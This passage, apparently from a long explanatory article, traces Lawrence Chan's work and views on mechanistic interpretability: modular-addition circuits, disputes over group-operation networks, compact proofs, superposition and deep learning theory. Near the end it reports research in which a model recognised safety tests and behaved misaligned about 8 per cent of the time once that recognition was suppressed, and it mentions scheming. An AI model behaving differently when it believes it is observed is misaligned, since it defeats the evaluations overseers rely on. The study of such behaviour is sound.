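Chan later helped to explain what the neurons do in Pizza networks. Averaging leaves the network with half the angle it needs, and Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, a paper Chan co-wrote, showed how the neurons double it. Each neuron applies ReLU to a wave with its own offset, φ, and passes the result on through weights that form a second wave with an offset of 2φ. The sum over many neurons approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle:

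∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π

The right-hand side is the score the network needs. In the trained network, the second offset was almost exactly twice the first, as the formula requires, and the finding held for another 150 transformers. Yip and colleagues could also use the formula to put an upper limit on the neurons' errors without trying every input. They studied networks with constant attention, so their result doesn't fully explain the original network, in which attention does some of the multiplying.

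### A dispute over the same networks

Zhong and colleagues had shown that different networks can solve the same task in different ways. Researchers have also disagreed about what a single kind of network does. The dispute began with universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar mechanisms. If the hypothesis is true, lessons from toy models should carry over to the models people use.

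Chughtai, Chan and Nanda tested this in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) on a family of tasks that includes modular addition. In their main example, the network receives two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects and must predict the result of doing one after the other. They proposed that the network turns each reordering into a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Mathematicians call a suitable set of matrices a representation, and the rotations in the addition network are a simple case.

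Two representations explained 85 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores, and keeping only those two reduced the loss by 70 per cent. Other networks learned different representations, or different numbers of them, depending on their random starting weights. The paper concluded that networks share a general method but that studying one network doesn't reveal the details of another. Chughtai ran all the experiments, and Chan mainly helped to clarify, frame and edit the work.

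Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and found a different algorithm. In their account, neurons detect whether the combined reordering belongs to particular cosets, which are sets of reorderings that share a feature, such as moving object 1 to position 5. A neuron's input cancels to zero when the combined reordering is in its coset. Knowing enough of the cosets it belongs to identifies the answer.

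Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the simplest representation, whose matrices are just 1 or −1. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well, and they could not reproduce the rest. They also replaced ReLU, which discards negative totals, with a function that keeps their size. This should make a coset detector more reliable, and the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth, an improvement the matrix account did not predict.

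Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both accounts were incomplete. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, they showed that the neurons had the properties described in both papers, but that neither paper had explained how the neurons combine. Their own account also explained why networks prefer one of two representations with matrices of the same size, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The preferred one needs at least 25 neurons and the other needs 100.

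Wu and colleagues turned their explanation into compact proofs, which are formal guarantees of accuracy that take less computation than checking every input. The proofs guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of their 100 networks. They could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone, although they cautioned that a failed proof is not strong evidence against an explanation. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the effects were in the same direction as before. Passing these tests was therefore only weak evidence for an explanation, although failing them could have shown that it was wrong.

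In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits all follow one template. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network picks the one candidate that appears in every set. Similarly, the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. They found that the number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts.

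This restores a form of universality but loses detail, because the template doesn't specify whether a given network uses the Clock or the Pizza. There is also some evidence that a language model people use shares a mechanism across tasks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which uses a single base-10 addition mechanism both for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month is six months after August.

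### "Fooling yourself" and how to avoid it

Chan's remark about the incomplete understanding of grokking was a footnote to a broader argument. He wrote that one of the biggest problems in interpretability is "fooling yourself" into believing you have discovered something profound when you have misread the evidence. Researchers may say they have understood grokking or found induction heads, but why should anyone think the result is real, let alone useful for dangerous future systems? The dispute over reorderings shows how easily researchers can fool themselves. Careful researchers studied tiny networks, with every input available and the mathematics fully known, and still published explanations that missed how the neurons work together.

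Chan saw two ways to guard against it. One is to build an explanation from the bottom up, with compelling evidence at every level of detail, until it covers all the behaviour of interest, ideally with a proof. He warned that this is very hard and that deep learning "has not been kind to this approach". The other is to take a real system and do something difficult with it that existing knowledge and techniques cannot do. The theory behind such a success may be partly wrong, but it is real enough to have produced something of value.

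Chan made this argument while discussing a 2024 paper that linked language models' refusals of harmful requests to a single internal direction. Many people care about refusal, and open models and datasets are available, so he thought a success there would be a better argument for the method than a success on an obscure topic. He did not think refusal was necessarily more relevant to catastrophic risk than, say, why models make things up.

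Shlegeris asked how these results were more grounded than other interpretability work. Chan replied that they were no more grounded than other studies using similarly simple methods, and that he had been defending the choice of topic more than the paper. But he thought such work, on phenomena that researchers had not picked for convenience, was generally more grounded than much of mechanistic interpretability. Improving on the best methods for a practical problem, he said, would certainly be more grounded than finding an internal feature that correlates with something.

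Shlegeris agreed with that last point but doubted that the technique improved on existing methods. Another participant answered that people had reacted to it as effective, which would have been unlikely if they already had better tools. Shlegeris called this a very reasonable criticism. Elsewhere in the discussion, he accepted that the results were slightly better because they addressed a topic the field already cared about, rather than one picked because it would work.

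The favourable reception did not settle the matter, because it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison with the best alternative. Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, conceded that it made no such comparison. He later pointed to the technique's wide use as a sign that it beat the alternatives on at least some measure, though he didn't know why people preferred it.

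## Understanding whole models, 2023 to 2026: Chan's hopes, doubts and changes of mind

In September 2023, despite his criticisms of circuit research, Chan saw "a decent chance" that researchers could understand most of what the most capable models do by working up from their low-level parts. He called this aim ambitious mechanistic interpretability. He thought success would help people detect deceptive models, find out what models know and oversee their work. But he also listed whether the aim was possible at all as an open question.

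### Four obstacles

Chan named four problems that stood in the way. Researchers lacked a good language for stating explanations. Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing each offered one, but he found both unsatisfactory, even though he had helped create causal scrubbing. Researchers also lacked good measures of an explanation's quality. Most scores, including loss recovered, only measure whether an explanation reproduces the network's outputs, and Chan wanted to know whether a bad explanation could still score well.

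It was also unknown what the basic units of a network are. They might be single neurons, groups of neurons, or particular combinations of activity spread over many neurons. Chan thought the work would be hard to automate without an answer.

The last problem was that explanations were either incomplete or about trivial tasks. Researchers had put most of their effort into larger models, but Chan thought it more important to explain complex tasks and to explain them fully. His example of an incomplete explanation was the name circuit in GPT-2, which scored about 50 per cent. He thought ambitious interpretability would need far better explanations, and would need to explain behaviour more interesting than simple algorithms.

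### Memorised facts

Chan gave his strongest reason for doubt in a comment on "Fact Finding", a series of posts by Nanda and others at Google DeepMind. They had tried hard to work out how a language model recalls facts, and had failed. Chan agreed that large models memorise some things outright, in which case there may be no structure to explain.

A model that has memorised a thousand people's birthdays might turn each name into an arbitrary code and then look up the code in a stored list. Two similar names might become 7319 and 0285, which yield 3 May and 19 November. Because the codes carry no information about the people, researchers could confirm every entry and still be unable to predict the next one. A full explanation would be about as long as the list, whereas a single formula covers all 12,769 inputs in modular addition.

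Chan called this the "pathological worst case", but he had evidence that models do something like it. They can often reproduce canary strings, random sequences that people put in documents to check whether a model has trained on them.

Chan hoped that no "interesting" cognition depends heavily on memorisation of this kind. A model planning a cyberattack, for example, might draw on thousands of memorised details about software. Researchers might never learn how it stores them, but could still recognise the planning that uses them. Chan wrote that, without a conceptual breakthrough, most of his hope lay in uses of interpretability that don't require understanding how models recall facts. This hope depends on facts and reasoning being separable inside the model. Nanda and colleagues separated memorisation from the general algorithm in the modular-addition network, but only after they had worked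 out the algorithm.

### Compact proofs

One of the two projects Chan took up after leaving ARC Evals offered a stricter measure of an explanation's quality. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which Chan wrote with seven others, introduced the kind of guarantee that Wu and colleagues later used in the dispute over reorderings.

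Each transformer received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to give the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is. This brute-force proof requires no understanding of the network, but every extra number in the input makes it at least 64 times longer, and four numbers was the most the team could manage.

The network's single attention head attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so 50 receives about 41 times as much as 47. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A shorter proof can therefore limit its checks to sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and assume the worst-case order. The table gives averages for 151 networks that started from different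 random weights.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid checking numbers three at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks' real accuracy was 99.9 per cent throughout. The shorter proofs guarantee less because they must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to resampling ablation, except that each unexplained part gets its most damaging value instead of a random one. They created 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network. They also found suggestive evidence that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees.

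Proofs are less likely than a loss-recovered score to make a wrong explanation look right. The mathematical argument holds for any network of the same design, so a wrong explanation can lead to a weak guarantee but never to a false one. This partly answers Chan's question about measures of quality. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by other methods, because the proofs reward both accuracy and simplicity.

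But the strictness creates a problem that the team called structureless noise. Suppose the right answer leads by 50 points, and 100 unexplained parts each add or subtract 1 point. If the signs are effectively random, they mostly cancel and typically shift the result by about 10 points, so the network is almost always right. But a proof that can't rule out all 100 parts shifting the result in the same direction must allow for a shift of 100 points, so it can't guarantee the right answer. Gross and colleagues warned that such worst cases grow quickly from one component to the next, even when the noise they measured was small. The problem appeared even in networks with one layer and one attention head, so it is a serious obstacle to proofs about large models.

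### Computing with overlapping features

The other project concerned the units of analysis. Many researchers think networks use superposition, representing more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Earlier toy models had mostly shown how a network could store overlapping features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), which Chan co-wrote, showed how a network could also compute with them.

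Their main task is to work out, for every pair in a set of features, whether both are present. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs. The obvious design gives each pair its own neuron, which adds the two features (1 for present, 0 for absent), subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive.

The more efficient design connects each neuron to a random selection of features. To check whether A and B are both present, the network averages all the neurons connected to both. If only A and B are present, each of these neurons outputs 1. If D is present too, the neurons also connected to D output 2, but there are few of these, so the average stays close to 1. The method works only if few features are present at once, since otherwise there would be too much interference to average out.

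With this design, the number of neurons grows no faster than roughly the two-thirds power of the number of features, while the number of pairs grows as the square of the number of features. Hänni and colleagues also designed layers that clean up accumulated errors, so a deep network can carry out many successive logical steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network with 10,000 neurons per layer could imitate a logical circuit a million gates wide.

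Those factors matter in practice. Even in the simplest version, where the inputs don't overlap, the bound on the number of neurons includes the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. For 1,000 features, that factor alone is more than 5 million, about ten times the number of pairs. The theorem therefore guarantees a saving only for extremely large numbers of features, not at this size.

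The work still gives a reason not to treat the neuron as the basic unit, because each neuron takes part in many calculations. Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already contains the answer for every pair, in a form that a weighted sum can read off. So researchers who can read a combination of features from a network can't conclude from that alone that training put it there or that the network uses it.

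### Second thoughts

Chan reviewed his 2023 post in December 2024, after returning to METR. He regretted leaving, because he had undervalued METR's resources and what he could do there, though he thought the decision had made sense at the time. He wrote that his earlier ideas about interpretability "weren't that great", although he still found compact proofs and computation in superposition interesting. The workshop he had organised was so crowded that fire rules kept people out, but he wasn't sure how much it had done for AI safety.

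He also regretted the name "ambitious mech interp" and the fact that his post had become the main reference for it. He would have preferred a more neutral name, such as "rigorous model internals", and a separate post to explain it. "Rigorous" describes a standard of evidence rather than the size of the goal, as "ambitious" does.

By February 2026 Chan no longer did interpretability research, but he returned to the question of units. He imagined a model that sorts twenty pictures into blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. Researchers could describe it as using two features (colour and shape), four features (one for each kind of object) or twenty (one for each picture). Even if the model uses colour and shape, a method for finding features might return the four kinds of object instead.

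Chan used to argue that such a method would be useless because it finds something other than the network's own variables, but by early 2024 he thought it could be useful. For example, if researchers can confirm that the network treats all blue eggs alike, they can test four cases rather than every possible picture. He accepted that a description in the wrong variables would probably make wrong predictions in new situations. As far as he knew, the only features anyone could definitively call a network's true units came from toy models trained on algorithmic tasks.

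### Deep learning theory

In April 2026, Chan turned to a different route to understanding models in *Quick Paper Review*. He reviewed "There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning", in which Simon and colleagues argued that such a theory was emerging under the name "learning mechanics", which uses broad statistics to predict how training goes on average. They compared learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and tests of behaviour to psychology.

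Chan found the case that there would be some theory stronger than the case that it would be broad or useful. Learning mechanics isn't meant to identify the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to audit one rigorously. For this reason, he considered it much less ambitious than even moderate versions of mechanistic interpretability. He also thought it had mostly explained results that were already known. The main exception was μP, a method that lets engineers choose settings such as the learning rate on a small network and reuse them on a larger one.

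Chan wrote in a reply to a commenter that toy models of superposition had "arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory". They had led to sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. At least one leading AI company was using variants of these in production. He added that this success did not come from work on computation in superposition, to which he had contributed.

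Three days after the review, Chan partly took back his criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had based much of his view on one way of studying networks with infinitely many neurons per layer, in which the weights move so little during training that the network never learns new features, as real networks do. Mean-field theory takes the infinite limit in a different way that lets features change during training.

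Chan already admired μP but had credited it to the genius of one researcher, Greg Yang. He then learned that Yang's work had grown out of earlier mean-field research at Google Brain on how signals travel through a network. He wrote "Oops" on realizing that at least one tradition in deep learning theory had built up results over time and made predictions that experiments confirmed.

The retraction was limited, as Chan still thought that a theory of why trained networks generalise, or of which features they learn, was "far from established". He agreed with a commenter that μP was probably not relevant to safety. He valued it as evidence that theory could produce something useful, the same standard he had applied to interpretability. He had not opposed theory in general, and had also said that the field should invest much more in it.

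He was blunter about interpretability in a comment from around the same time about people learning Go and chess from AI programs. He wrote that the programs can't explain their moves in English and that interpretability is "incredibly far from extracting useful insights" from them. More recent posts on his LessWrong profile, LawrenceC, are about other subjects, including a disputed estimate of the size of GPT-5.5.

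### How much understanding is enough?

In 2023 Chan broadly agreed with Greenblatt that researchers should pursue ambitious interpretability rather than narrower versions. Greenblatt argued in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* that such work might need to explain about 99 per cent of a large model's performance. By his rough calculation, losing 2 per cent would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5. Chan raised the same problem with high loss-recovered scores.

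Nanda found the point compelling but doubted the threshold. He thought most of the difference relevant to safety came from a few crucial places where GPT-4 was right and GPT-3.5 was wrong, so researchers might be able to study those directly. The other side replied that explaining even a few such abilities would probably involve much of the rest of the model. They also doubted that a complete explanation could rule out scheming (when a model secretly pursues its own goals), because parts understood separately might interact in unforeseen ways.

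Nanda's team has since given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's disappointment with progress and recommends measuring research by its results on concrete tasks. Its leading example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in some safety tests but often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers weakened the internal signal associated with this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8 per cent of the time.

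They did this with only a partial understanding of the model, and on a real system, as Chan had recommended. But Google DeepMind notes how hard it is to show that such a change reveals hidden behaviour and is not a side effect of the intervention. The best signal came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, on which the team had already cut back its research, did no better. That result weakens Chan's argument from their use in production, since a company can use a tool that is no better than a simpler one.

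Google DeepMind's team would judge ambitious reverse engineering by the same practical results as everything else. Chan was more permissive, arguing in a reply to another researcher, Garrett Baker, that people should judge exploratory work by its own aim.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that methods that work for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, especially on future models unlike today's. He conceded that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise, but he thought researchers could track progress by starting with weaker measures and moving to harder ones, such as full causal scrubbing.

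Gao pointed to his team's sparse networks, in which most connections are absent. In these networks, half a dozen neurons and attention channels could explain behaviour about as complex as GPT-2's name task, for which the original circuit needed more than two dozen whole attention heads. However, the team had trained the networks from scratch to be easy to understand and tested them with mean ablation. Gao guessed that the technique would extend to existing models, but that remains to be shown. A commenter objected that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that any less complete explanation might miss hidden structure.

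The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began, avoids part of this objection by having computers search for the explanations. Its founder, Paul Christiano, returned as executive director in mid-2026. In *Returning to ARC* he describes a plan to explain why a network does well in training, use the explanation to predict what it will do in new situations, and then train it to behave better. The plan assumes that good explanations exist for everything computers do, which Christiano thinks is very likely. It also assumes that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not.

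Christiano puts the overall chance of achieving the centre's most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. He considers ambitious mechanistic interpretability a similar bet, but significantly less likely to succeed. One of the centre's most ambitious goals is to separate what a model has learned about the world from the mechanisms that use that knowledge, and Chan's answer to the problem of memorisation also depends on that separation.
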